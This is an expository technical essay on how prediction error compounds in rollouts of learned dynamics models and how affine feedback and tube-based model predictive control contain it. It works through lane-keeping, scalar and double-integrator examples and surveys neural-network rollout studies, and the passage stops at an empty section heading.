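# Growth of uncertainty in multi-step predictions from learned models, and its containment by affine feedback

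## Planning with a learned model, with and without feedback

Many controllers for robots, vehicles and chemical plants use a model of the system to predict the results of possible courses of action, then carry out the best one. Where engineers cannot derive the model from physics alone, they fit it to recorded data, and a fitted model is never exact. Its errors matter more the further ahead the controller predicts, because each predicted step starts from the result of the previous one. Feedback limits the effect of these errors while the system runs by correcting actions based on the state the system has actually reached. A planner can also account for this feedback in advance, when it calculates how far the system might drift off course.

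### States, actions and learned models

A car keeping its lane is a simple example. The *state*, x, describes the system at one moment. For a real car it would include heading and speed, but the ideas can be shown with one number, the distance in metres from the middle of the lane to the centre of the car, positive to the left. The *action*, u, is what the controller applies, here the sideways shift that the steering produces in one time step. *Constraints* are limits on the state or the action. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane stays between the lines as long as x is between −0.9 and 0.9, and the steering can shift the car only so far in one step.

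The next state is f(x, u, w), where f is the system's dynamics and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Often nobody knows f fully. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the *learned model* that replaces f as the sum of a part that captures prior knowledge, such as the physics of tyres, and a part fitted to recorded states and actions. With no prior knowledge, the fitted part is the whole model. The fitted part may be a linear regression, a neural network or a *Gaussian process* (GP), a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for an unknown function's value at any input.

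Such a model usually predicts one step. To predict further ahead, the planner feeds the predicted state and the next action into the model, and repeats. The result is a *rollout*, and the number of steps it covers is the *horizon*. Models that report their own uncertainty usually predict one step too. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a GP gives a variance for the next step only, and that the planner needs further approximations to carry that variance along the horizon.

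A system that satisfies its constraints now may be unable to satisfy them later. For example, a car can be in its lane but heading for the roadside so fast that no steering can keep it on the road. Planners therefore often require the plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a region from which a known backup controller keeps the system within its constraints.

### Fixed actions and rules

An *open-loop action sequence* is a list of actions that the planner fixes in advance, regardless of which states occur later. In a *closed-loop prediction*, the planner uses a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action, so later actions depend on the states reached. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, treats the fixed list as a degenerate policy, which at step three, for example, returns the same action wherever the car is.

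Suppose the car starts 0.8 metres left of centre and the steering input u adds to the offset x, so that without wind the next offset is x + u. One controller halves the offset at each step by setting u = −x/2. Another computes the inputs this rule would give in advance and stores them as the list −0.4, −0.2, −0.1. In still air, with an exact model, the car takes the same path under both controllers. Now suppose a gust pushes the car 0.2 metres to the left during the first step.

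| Step | Either controller, no gust | Stored list, with gust | Rule, with gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

At step three, the car using the stored list is still 0.2 metres off its planned path, while the car using the rule is 0.05 metres off. Without the gust, the list and the rule produce the same actions, because every future state can be predicted exactly from the start. The rule can then be evaluated in advance, and measuring the car's position along the way adds nothing. When the model is slightly off or the wind blows, each measurement provides new information, which only the rule uses.

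### Replanning is not feedback inside the prediction

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is the standard way to plan with a model while the system runs. As Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the controller optimises a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, applies only the first, and solves the problem again from the resulting state. Rawlings and McAllister, in *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control*, find a complete description of the idea in a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, who add that without disturbances or other unknowns, the recomputed plan should match the rest of the previous one.

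MPC measures and replans at every step, so the running system has feedback, but the plan inside it may have none. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, notes that the MPC law is feedback even though its predictions are open-loop. This is easy to overlook in a controller that ignores uncertainty, because it predicts a single trajectory and doesn't compute how far the real one might stray. It becomes a problem when the planner does account for uncertainty. With a fixed list of actions, the planner computes the spread of states that would result if the car went through the whole list without any corrections, even though the controller will measure the car's position and correct it at the next step.

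Reiter and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty forecasts "unrealistically conservative". Diehl, in *Robust Dynamic Optimization*, gives the example of a car turning a corner. A plan that ignores uncertainty cuts the corner so tightly that the car would often crash, given the set of positions it might actually occupy. Open-loop robust MPC moves the centre of that set away from the corner. The car then takes a wider turn than it needs to, because the plan doesn't account for the steering corrections the controller will make before the car reaches the corner.

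In the lane example, planning with fixed actions can fail altogether, which is worse than being too cautious. If gusts can shift the car by up to 0.2 metres a step, five gusts from the same side can move it 1 metre, and a prediction with fixed actions has to allow for that. The lane leaves only 0.9 metres on either side of centre. No list of actions keeps every possible outcome between the lines over five steps, so the planning problem is *infeasible* and the optimiser has no plan to return, even though the halving rule would keep the car comfortably in the lane. Reiter and colleagues note that practical controllers often replace hard limits with penalties so that the optimiser always returns a plan. The penalties don't correct the forecast, though.

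*Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) cites these feasibility problems, along with stability problems, as the reason to search over feedback policies instead of action lists. Parsi (2023), in *Once upon a time step*, objects to the more basic requirement that the planned trajectory satisfy the constraints under every possible error along the whole horizon. The system carries out only the first action of each plan, and much of the caution comes from ensuring that the later steps also satisfy the constraints.

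Rawlings and McAllister recount a case in which specialists missed the distinction between optimising actions and optimising policies. At a workshop in Houston in 1988, Shell's research team presented a min-max controller, which chose its actions against the worst case of the uncertainty. It turned out no more robust than ordinary MPC, which puzzled those present. A few years later, the control theorist David Mayne explained that the design optimised a sequence of actions, whereas robustness requires optimising over policies. A worst-case calculation over fixed actions assumes that the controller never reacts to what happens. The account is partly a recollection and concerns one benchmark problem, but the explanation does not depend on the details of the benchmark.

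Replanning alone can work when disturbances are small enough. Rawlings and McAllister give conditions under which ordinary MPC, with no model of such disturbances, brings the system close to its target and keeps it there. They replace hard limits on the state with penalties, because a planner that ignores disturbances cannot guarantee that the state will stay within hard limits when disturbances occur. The case for putting feedback into the prediction is therefore strongest when the limits are hard and the errors are not small, as is often true for a robot that runs on a model learned from limited data.

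### The nominal trajectory and the tube around it

The usual remedy splits the plan in two. The *nominal trajectory* consists of planned states z and planned actions v, which the planner computes as if the model were exact. To these it adds a rule for deviations, the *affine feedback law*:

u = v + K(x − z)

Here x − z is the deviation of the real state from the planned one. The *feedback gain* K, a matrix when the state has several components, sets how strongly each deviation changes the action. In the lane example K is −0.5. After the gust the car is at 0.6 instead of the planned 0.4, so the action is the planned −0.2 plus −0.5 × 0.2, which gives −0.3, the same as under the halving rule.

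*Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2021) describes u in this formula as a what-if input, because u depends on an error that has not yet occurred. The planner cannot predict exactly where the car will be in three steps, but it can calculate how the controller would respond to each possible position, and that is enough to narrow the range of positions it has to consider.

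That range is the *tube*, a sequence of sets around the nominal trajectory, one for each step, meant to contain every state the real system could reach. Its width depends on the disturbances, the model error and the gain. With gusts of up to 0.2 metres a step, the tube in the lane example reaches 0.3 metres to each side of the plan after two steps, compared with 0.4 metres for fixed actions. The difference grows with the horizon.

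*Constraint tightening* uses the tube to set stricter limits on the plan. If the real car must satisfy |x| ≤ 0.9 and the tube reaches a distance r to each side, the planner requires |z| ≤ 0.9 − r. Two steps ahead, where r is 0.3 metres, the nominal path must stay within 0.6 metres of the centre. The feedback responds to a deviation of 0.3 metres with 0.15 metres of extra steering, so the planner must also reserve that much of the steering range and limit the nominal action v to the rest. Up to a point, a stronger gain gives a narrower tube but leaves less steering for the plan.

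Whether the correction in the formula acts directly on the real car depends on how each new plan starts, and Schwenkel and colleagues compare several options. If the planner starts the nominal trajectory at the state it has just measured, x − z is zero when the controller applies the first action, so the correction K(x − z) is zero too. The gain then affects the car only through the forecast, where it narrows the tube and so allows a different plan. If the new plan instead continues from the old nominal state, the controller applies the correction in full.

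Papers differ on whether planning with a feedback law fixed in advance counts as open-loop or closed-loop. *Feedback min max model predictive control* calls a design "open-loop" when it optimises one sequence of adjustments to a given stabilising law, because the optimiser still chooses only a sequence. Reiter and colleagues call planning with a precomputed feedback law closed-loop. Their usage fits the definition above, because the predicted actions depend on the predicted states.

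### Why planners settle for affine laws

The best response to a deviation need not be proportional to it. A driver with a ditch on the left and an empty lane on the right should react more sharply to a drift to the left, and an affine law with a single gain cannot do that. Finding a better policy is computationally hard. A list of ten actions for the car is just ten numbers, while a policy assigns an action to every possible state at every step. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) calls the search over all policies intractable because it runs through an infinite-dimensional space of functions. The paper therefore considers only actions that are affine in the past disturbances, an approach closely related to the law above.

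One alternative is to plan with a tree that branches at every step, with a separate action for each way the disturbances might turn out. According to Rawlings and McAllister, sampling s disturbances per step over a horizon of N steps makes the problem s^N times larger. Three possible gusts at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences.

With an affine law and a fixed K, the optimiser again chooses only the numbers v, and there are as many of them as in a plan without feedback. For linear systems, Mayne describes v + Kx as a common choice, with K chosen so that deviations die out. This is the same law with the term −Kz absorbed into v. When the model is linear and the disturbance adds to the state, the deviation evolves in the same way whatever the nominal plan is, so engineers can compute the tube once, before the system runs. Letting the optimiser choose K as well loses some of this simplicity.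 Reiter and colleagues warn that the direct version of that problem is highly nonconvex even for linear systems, so an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution.

### What the tube has to cover

Two kinds of uncertainty enter the forecast. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data about the system, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. Schoellig and colleagues give an example in which a car crosses hilly ground and a model learns the height profile from noisy measurements, with one stretch left unmeasured. A GP has wide error bands over that stretch. This uncertainty is epistemic, since new measurements there would narrow the bands. The uncertainty from gusts of wind is aleatoric, since the next gust stays unpredictable no matter how much the car has driven.

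Disturbances and model errors also accumulate differently along a rollout. Gusts may come from either side and partly cancel, whereas a model that underestimates the slope of a road surface is likely to be wrong in the same direction at every step on that surface. Schoellig and colleagues mention that some methods for propagating GP uncertainty ignore this correlation between successive errors to keep the calculation manageable. The feedback law responds to a deviation in the same way whether a disturbance or a model error caused it.

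Robust and stochastic MPC describe uncertainty differently, whatever its source. Robust MPC assumes a bounded set of disturbances and requires the constraints to hold for all of them. Stochastic MPC uses a probability distribution. If that distribution is unbounded, as a Gaussian is, hard limits on the state cannot be guaranteed. Mayne describes two ways to soften them, requiring them to hold either on average or with probability at least 1 − ε for some small ε. The controller then tightens the constraints using the standard deviations of its predictions. In a driving example, Schoellig and colleagues require the predicted mean speed plus β times its standard deviation to stay below the speed limit. A larger β gives more confidence that the car will stay below the limit, but makes it drive more slowly.

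Worst-case sets support a stronger guarantee than distributions do, but *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) criticizes them for often ignoring the statistics of the disturbance, so that a one-in-a-million run of gusts can count as much as ordinary wind. Distributions avoid this problem but have to be the right ones, which is difficult to ensure with a learned model. Schoellig and colleagues show that a GP with badly chosen settings can give narrow error bands where its mean prediction is wrong, and a tube built on those bands will be too thin.

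## How error grows and how feedback limits it: a worked example

In the lane example, an uncorrected offset stays the same from one step to the next. In other systems, a deviation can grow, as when a broom balanced on a hand starts to tilt, or die out, as when a hanging pendulum comes back to rest after a nudge. The width of the tube depends largely on which of these happens, and feedback narrows the tube by changing how deviations evolve.

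### The error system

Take a linear model with one state, x(next) = ax + bu + w, where a and b are known numbers and w is whatever the model fails to predict. The nominal trajectory follows the same equation without w, so z(next) = az + bv. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation for the deviation e = x − z:

e(next) = ae + b(u − v) + w

With fixed actions u equals v, and the middle term vanishes. Under the affine feedback law u − v equals Ke, so

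e(next) = (a + bK)e + w

This is the *error system*. When the state has several components, a and b become matrices A and B. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) chooses K to make the error system stable. *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints* (2025) describes including such a K as standard practice, because it keeps the tube bounded.

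Write λ for the growth factor a + bK, which is just a when the actions are fixed. If the deviation starts at zero, then after k steps it is

e(k) = w(k−1) + λw(k−2) + … + λ^(k−1) w(0)

Each error enters at full size, and every later step multiplies it by λ. If no single error exceeds d, the largest possible deviation, which is the half-width of the tube, is

s(k) = d(1 + |λ| + … + |λ|^(k−1)) = d(1 − |λ|^k)/(1 − |λ|)

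When |λ| is 1, the sum is kd. A planner can compute the sum step by step from s(next) = |λ|s + d. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2019) builds a recursion of this form into a planner for nonlinear systems, with |λ| replaced by a rate at which some feedback law brings neighbouring trajectories together. The tube then adds only one number per step to the optimiser's problem.

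### Unstable, marginal and stable systems

Now let x(next) = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. With fixed actions, the half-width after k steps is 0.5(1.2^k − 1). Feedback with K = −0.7 reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5, so the half-width is 0.2(1 − 0.5^k) and never exceeds 0.2. The table compares this system with a stable one, in which 0.9 replaces 1.2 and K is −0.4.

| Step | Factor 1.2, fixed actions | Factor 1.2, K = −0.7 | Factor 0.9, fixed actions | Factor 0.9, K = −0.4 |
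|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Limit | none | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Action reserved for corrections | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the unstable system with fixed actions, the first error of 0.1 has grown to 3.2 by step 20, and later errors account for the rest of the tube's width. In the stable system the same errors fade, and the tube levels off at 1.0 without feedback. The marginal case, with a factor of 1, lies between them. The car in the lane is an example, since the half-width of its tube with fixed actions grows by 0.2 metres at every step.

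Open-loop error does not always grow without bound, and in stable systems fixed actions can even work better than feedback. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies controllers that learn by imitating an expert. Such a controller may respond badly to states the expert never visited, so its feedback can amplify errors. If the system is stable by itself, playing out a sequence of actions without feedback gives deviations time to die down, and the paper proves that this avoids exponential growth of error.

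A single growth factor does not describe real tasks well. For *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) took twelve simulated robot manipulation tasks, added a small error to one action, and replayed the rest of the sequence unchanged. He counted a starting state as unstable if the fitted trend showed the deviation at least doubling over the measured window, and as stable if it showed the deviation at least halving. In both cases the trend had to be statistically clear. Over 24 steps, between 3% and 31% of states were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states, and at most 5.5% were stable. Over the first 8 steps, 40% to 85% were unstable. Deviations tended to grow quickly and then level off, so extrapolating from the first few steps would greatly overestimate the later error.

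Goyal also let the robot's learned policy choose a new action at every step after the error. This often stopped the clear growth but seldom made the deviation shrink. The policies had learned by imitation and were not designed to bring trajectories back together, so the result is not evidence against a well-chosen K. It does show that choosing a new action at every step does not always limit error the way the feedback in the table does.

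### What the corrections cost

A deviation of s can require a correction of up to |K|s, which is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 in the unstable example. If the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction, the nominal plan can use only 0.86. In the stable example, the planner can either keep all the action for the plan and accept a half-width of 1.0, or reserve 0.08 for corrections and reduce the half-width to 0.2. The unstable system needs feedback over a long horizon, because fixed actions could let the state drift more than 4.5 from zero within 13 steps. With |u| ≤ 1 and errors of up to 0.1, no controller can guarantee bringing it back from there.

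In the unstable system, a weaker gain can require more action. K = −0.3 leaves a growth factor of 0.9 and a half-width of 1.0, so the planner has to reserve 0.3, over twice as much as with K = −0.7. The weak gain lets deviations build up, and correcting large deviations takes more action even at a low gain. At K = −1.2, the controller cancels each deviation in one step. The half-width is then 0.1, the smallest possible because each new error arrives before the controller can respond to it, and the reserve falls to 0.12.

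Engineers rarely make the gain this strong. The example has no delay or sensor noise, but in a real system a strong gain would pass sensor noise on to the actuator. *Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2019) limits the bandwidth of the feedback, roughly how fast it corrects, because actuators have limits and fast corrections can excite dynamics that the model leaves out. It also finds that a higher bandwidth increases the influence of the uncertainty, so it recommends improving the model to narrow the tube without fast corrections.

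### Errors that repeat

The worst-case calculation allows w to take any value up to 0.1 at each step, but a learned model's errors tend to repeat, as they do on the road whose slope the model underestimates. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the model error as an unknown but fixed function of the state and action. Under that assumption, a system that stays near one state meets almost the same error at every step.

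A *double integrator*, whose state is a position and a velocity, shows how constant and independent errors grow differently. At each step, the position increases by the velocity, and the velocity increases by the action plus an error. A constant error of 0.01 raises the velocity by 0.01 per step, so after 20 steps the position is off by 0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 1.90. If the errors are instead independent from step to step, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the position after 20 steps is 0.01 × √(0² + 1² + … + 19²), or about 0.50. With a constant error, the position error grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. With independent errors, its standard deviation grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.5.

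Inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle by summing measured accelerations, has the same problem. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, gives the example of an accelerometer with a constant bias of 0.02 m/s². The velocity error grows in proportion to time and the position error in proportion to time squared, so after a minute the position is off by 36 metres. If the velocity instead has independent noise, the position error grows only with the square root of time.

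*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) compares two versions of x(next) = 0.95x + θ + w, where w is ordinary noise and θ stands for the model error. In one version, θ is drawn once and kept for the whole run, and in the other it is redrawn at every step. The variance after one step is the same in both. Over many steps, however, a constant θ with standard deviation σ contributes a spread that approaches 20σ, while a redrawn θ contributes about 3.2σ. A planner that carries a variance along the horizon and treats a constant error as if it were redrawn would therefore use a tube far too thin. The two versions correspond to extremes of a Gaussian process. If the unknown function varies slowly compared with how far the state moves, its error acts like a constant, and if it varies very quickly, its error acts like noise.

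The mistake is common. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found it in earlier work on propagating uncertainty, and Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, note that it is implicit in predicting one step at a time. Hewing and colleagues avoid it by drawing a next state at random and adding it to the model's data as if it were an observation before drawing the following one. Each simulated run then follows one consistent function, but the computation required grows with the cube of the horizon. Their linearised method, which requires less computation, was almost exact when the unknown quantity was a constant offset but made significant errors when it multiplied the state.

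A worst-case tube already covers persistent errors. In the scalar example with K = −0.7, a constant error of 0.1 makes the deviation converge to 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, the edge of the tube, so feedback bounds the effect of the error but does not remove it.

Suppose the feedback law for the double integrator adds −0.25 times the position deviation and −1 times the velocity deviation to the planned action. With a constant error of 0.01, the position settles 0.04 from its planned value, compared with 1.90 after 20 steps without feedback. The deviation can't return to zero because the law produces the −0.01 needed to cancel the error only while the position differs from the plan. To remove the offset, the controller would have to estimate the error and correct the plan or the model.

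Feedback also reduces the harm from wrongly assuming that errors are independent. With a growth factor of 0.95, a persistent error eventually gives 6.2 times the spread of an independent error of the same size, and with a factor of 0.5 it gives 1.7 times. Past errors fade faster under feedback, so it matters less whether they were all in the same direction.

### Model error that changes with the state and action

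So far d has been a fixed bound, but a model's error on the planned path may differ from its error where the system actually is. Suppose the model error can change by at most Lx for each unit of change in the state and by at most Lu for each unit of change in the action. These rates are *Lipschitz constants*. At a deviation e, the controller's action differs from the plan by Ke, so the model error can differ from its value on the planned path by at most (Lx + Lu|K|)|e|. This extra error feeds back into the recursion:

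s(next) = (|a + bK| + Lx + Lu|K|)s + d

The bound stays finite over an unlimited horizon only if the factor in brackets is below 1, which is the *containment condition*. With Lx = 0.2, Lu = 0.3 and K = −0.7, the factor in the unstable example is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.21 = 0.91. The limit of the half-width rises from 0.2 to 0.1/0.09, or 1.11, and the reserved action rises from 0.14 to 0.78. If the actuator can deliver at most 1, that leaves 0.22 for the plan.

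The condition also rules out gains that would work with a fixed error bound, such as K = −0.5. That gain would give a half-width of 0.33 if the error bound were fixed, but here the factor is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.05, so the half-width grows without limit. If Lu were 1 or more, no gain would satisfy the condition, because the uncertainty about an action's effect would be at least as large as its modelled effect. A correction might then have no effect or push the wrong way.

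Köhler and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for linear systems with uncertain parameters. The contraction rate ρ and the growth rate of the model error, L_w, which includes the effect of K, must add up to less than 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for the real system to stay close to the plan, because in the recursion every contribution is taken to push in the worst direction at once.

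A planner can also replace d with a bound that depends on the planned state and action, so the tube may shrink again where the model is more accurate. Köhler and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadrotor whose pitch and roll parameters could be wrong by 10%. The planner chose gentler manoeuvres, with peak tilts and tilt commands 30–70% lower than in a run with outside disturbances but exact parameters. With a constant error bound, they would have had to cut either the permitted tilts and commands or the parameter uncertainty by 85%.

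### Why the tube has to be small

For a nonlinear model, A and B are derivatives at the planned state and action, so the linear error equation is only approximate. The term it omits grows roughly with the square of the deviation. Scampicchio and colleagues review a one-step bound with a constant term from the GP's confidence interval, a term proportional to the deviation, and a term proportional to the deviation squared.

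Adding a quadratic term to the original example, with K = −0.7 and no other variation in the model error, gives s(next) = 0.5s + 0.5s² + d. With d = 0.1, the half-width settles at 0.28, compared with 0.2 earlier. However, a tube whose half-width starts above 0.72 grows without limit, because the quadratic term then adds more than the feedback removes. If d rises to 0.13, even a tube that starts at zero never settles. In *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026), the condition for keeping a system with many states in a fixed tube likewise amounts to requiring small disturbances and a small operating range.

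The gain may also work only near the plan. Engineers often compute K with a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), which finds the best gain for a linearised model and a quadratic cost. *Layered Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Robust Stabilization of Hybrid Systems* (2025) warns that the tube may be larger than the region in which such a controller can stabilise the real system. A linear calculation would then give a bounded tube even though feedback could not keep the real system inside it.

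These failures can be hard to see over a short horizon. In the quadratic example with d = 0.13, the half-width is still only 0.47 after 20 steps. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) notes that a tube over a finite horizon needs no contraction condition, since the planner can add up the errors whatever the growth factor. A tube that must hold indefinitely needs further conditions.

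### Several state variables

When A + BK is a matrix, engineers look at its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales deviations in certain directions (complex eigenvalues also rotate them). If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, all deviations eventually die out once new errors stop. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019) points out that the largest magnitude does not determine how deviations behave before they die out.

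The double integrator with gains of −0.25 and −1 has both eigenvalues at 0.5. If the position and velocity both start 1 above their planned values, the position deviation over the next four steps is 2, 1.75, 1.25 and 0.81. The action changes only the velocity, so the existing velocity carries the position further away before the correction takes effect.

Gains of −1 and −2 put both eigenvalues at zero, which removes any deviation in two steps. From the same start, the position and velocity deviations are 2 and −2 after one step and zero after two. The corrections are −3 and then 2, compared with −1.25 and −0.25 under the gentler gains. With errors of up to 0.01 per step, the stronger gains narrow the position tube from 0.04 to 0.01 but double the reserved action from 0.015 to 0.03.

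The *Kreiss constant* of a matrix measures this temporary growth. The largest growth of any deviation is at least this constant, and at most about 2.7 times the constant times the number of state variables. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) stresses that the growth can be arbitrarily large even when all the eigenvalues are inside the unit circle. A planner that checked only the eigenvalues could therefore miss a deviation that breaks a constraint before it dies out. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) shows that feedback can be designed to reduce the constant significantly.

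A badly chosen K can be worse than no feedback. In the stable scalar system, K = −2 changes the factor from 0.9 to −1.1, so the controller overcorrects and the deviation switches sign and grows by 10% at each step. This mistake is easier to make with a learned model, because a gain that suits the model may not suit the real system. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) therefore requires a single K that stabilises every model not yet ruled out, with deviations shrinking under the same measure of size for all of them.

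The size of the bound also depends on how deviation is measured, because a scalar recursion for s reduces a deviation in several directions to one number. In a two-state example from *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025), with errors of up to 0.05 in each state, a bound based on ordinary distance gives a tube of radius 0.65. Adding up the errors for each state separately gives half-widths of about 0.11 and 0.43.

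The discrepancy is larger in the quadrotor example of Köhler and colleagues. They first considered outside disturbances over a horizon of ten 0.3-second steps. Without feedback and with ordinary distance, the growth factor was 1.8 and the tube exceeded the constraints from the third step. Disturbances would have had to be 99% smaller for the tube to stay within the constraints over the whole horizon. With feedback and a distance measure designed to match the feedback, the growth factor was 0.944. The tube's final size was 0.37, on a scale where the constraints allow 1 around the target.

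Feedback does not account for all of this improvement, because the exponential growth came from the bound rather than from the quadrotor. In the paper's equations, the disturbances enter only the rates of change of the three position coordinates, and no other equation depends on position. With fixed actions, the deviation in the one coordinate that has a limit would therefore grow only in proportion to time, reaching at most 0.3 metres after three seconds. The target is one metre from that limit.

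## Neural-network rollouts: how fast prediction error compounds

In the worked example, the growth factor came from a known equation. For a neural network, nobody knows the factor in advance, so researchers measure how quickly a rollout departs from the real system. They usually replay recorded actions through the model and compare the predicted states with the recorded ones, which measures how error grows when the actions are fixed.

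### The system matters more than the network

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) ran this test on six systems. The simplest was a three-state linear system with all its eigenvalues set to a chosen value ρ. Three were simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a robot arm to a target and stabilising a quadrotor. The last two were real robots, the 27-gram Crazyflie quadrotor and the four-legged Unitree A1. For the simulated systems, they trained on 100 trajectories and tested on another 100. Most of the models were one-step neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, used singly or in ensembles of five. For comparison, they included a linear model and one that always predicts zero.

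When ρ was well below 1, error fell over the first steps, as the influence of the starting state faded, and then stayed level. For the most stable systems, it settled at about 0.0001, on a scale where 1 means an error as large as the state's whole range. As ρ approached 1, accuracy dropped quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot.

Other factors mattered less. More process noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster along the rollout. Going from 3 to 81 states hardly affected how fast the error grew, as long as the entries of the dynamics matrix stayed small enough not to amplify errors more. Much smaller or larger networks performed about the same, and 10 training trajectories were nearly as good as 100. No type of model was best on every robot.

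The result about data is weaker than it looks because each trajectory of the linear system had its own randomly drawn coefficients, with only ρ in common. The network therefore could not learn from other trajectories, however many, how the current one would respond to an action. When Lambert and colleagues removed the effect of the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold. Instability also hurt prediction, both by amplifying errors and by increasing the scale of the training data. The average size of a state was 0.03 at ρ = 0.5, 201 at ρ = 1 and about 700,000 at ρ = 1.1.

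A forecast can be useless even when its error has stopped growing. On the linear system, always predicting zero was about as accurate as the neural network. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levels off only after the predictions have become useless for control.

In an appendix, they made the prediction closed-loop by computing each action from the predicted state instead of replaying the recorded action. The error in the simulated tasks rose about tenfold. In the worked example, feedback reduced the error, but K suited the system. Here the controllers' gains were drawn randomly, and the learned model may have misjudged the effects of their corrections. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

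### Measurements from 2026

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested MoSim, a neural simulator with rigid-body physics built in. On data from a walking humanoid, its mean squared error grew mostly in the first 100 steps, rising from 0.69 after one step to 9.3 after 16 and 17.5 after 100, then reaching 20.4 after 200.

For a one-legged hopper, prediction error grew faster when the actions came mostly from an expert controller than when they were random. With random actions, the error rose from 0.01 after one step to 0.42 after 100. With mostly expert actions, it rose from 0.05 after one step to 30 after 100, and by step 200 the rollout had become numerically unstable. A hopper given random actions probably spends much of its time on the ground, where deviations grow less.

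In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feeding predictions back into a quadrotor model. They ran each model once on its own predictions and once with the true past states supplied at every step, then divided the first error by the second. For a network that predicts the state directly, the ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached 2.4 at step 60, three seconds ahead. The ratio at step 60 was 1.4 for their own model, which predicts a compressed representation of the state and uses equations of motion to recover position and attitude.

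### A bound on rollout error

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how fast rollout error can grow. Suppose the model's one-step prediction is wrong by at most Δ at every state and action. Suppose also that one step of the model multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L_model, and one step of the real system by at most L_true. If L is the smaller of these two constants, then for a fixed action sequence the error after n steps is at most

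Δ(1 + L + … + L^(n−1))

This has the same form as the tube's half-width in the worked example, with L in place of |λ| and Δ in place of d.

The theorem also covers random systems if their randomness consists of choosing among deterministic rules with probabilities that do not depend on the state. Error is then measured by the *Wasserstein distance* between the predicted and true distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Without randomness, this is the ordinary distance between the predicted and true states.

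Because L is the smaller constant, a very smooth model can keep L low even when the real system is unstable, but the model's error then appears in Δ. Suppose the real system is x(next) = 1.2x and the model is x(next) = 0.9x. Then L is 0.9 and the sum stays finite, but the one-step error is 0.3|x|, so Δ is large unless the state stays near zero. In experiments on a cart-pole and a pendulum, Asadi and colleagues limited the network's Lipschitz constant by limiting the size of its weights, and an intermediate limit led to the best controllers.

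The bound is exact for a linear model that is off by the same constant at every step. Elsewhere it can be far too high, because L measures error growth in the worst direction at the worst state. In the three-state system of Lambert and colleagues, with ρ = 0.5 and the remaining entries of the dynamics matrix at their maximum of 1, L is 2.5 when error is measured by the largest error in any state. With one-step errors of up to 0.01 in each state, the bound after 20 steps is over 600,000. Adding up the actual effect of every error shows that the deviation cannot exceed 0.18 at any step.

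Physical limits also keep errors down. Lambert and colleagues trained networks on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model in which tiny differences grow exponentially at first. The real and predicted trajectories both stayed in a bounded region, so the error levelled off at about the size of that region. MoSim's humanoid error also grew much more slowly than the worst case. Its square root was 5.4 times as large after 200 steps as after one, whereas even L = 1 would allow 200-fold growth.

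Real error can exceed a bound calculated from test data. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, a paper from October 2026, relaxes the condition on the one-step error so that it has to hold only at the states and actions the rollouts visit. A training or test loss is an average over recorded states, so the error at some of them can be higher, and the loss may be a poor measure of the error at states a new plan would reach.

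### Plans that leave the data

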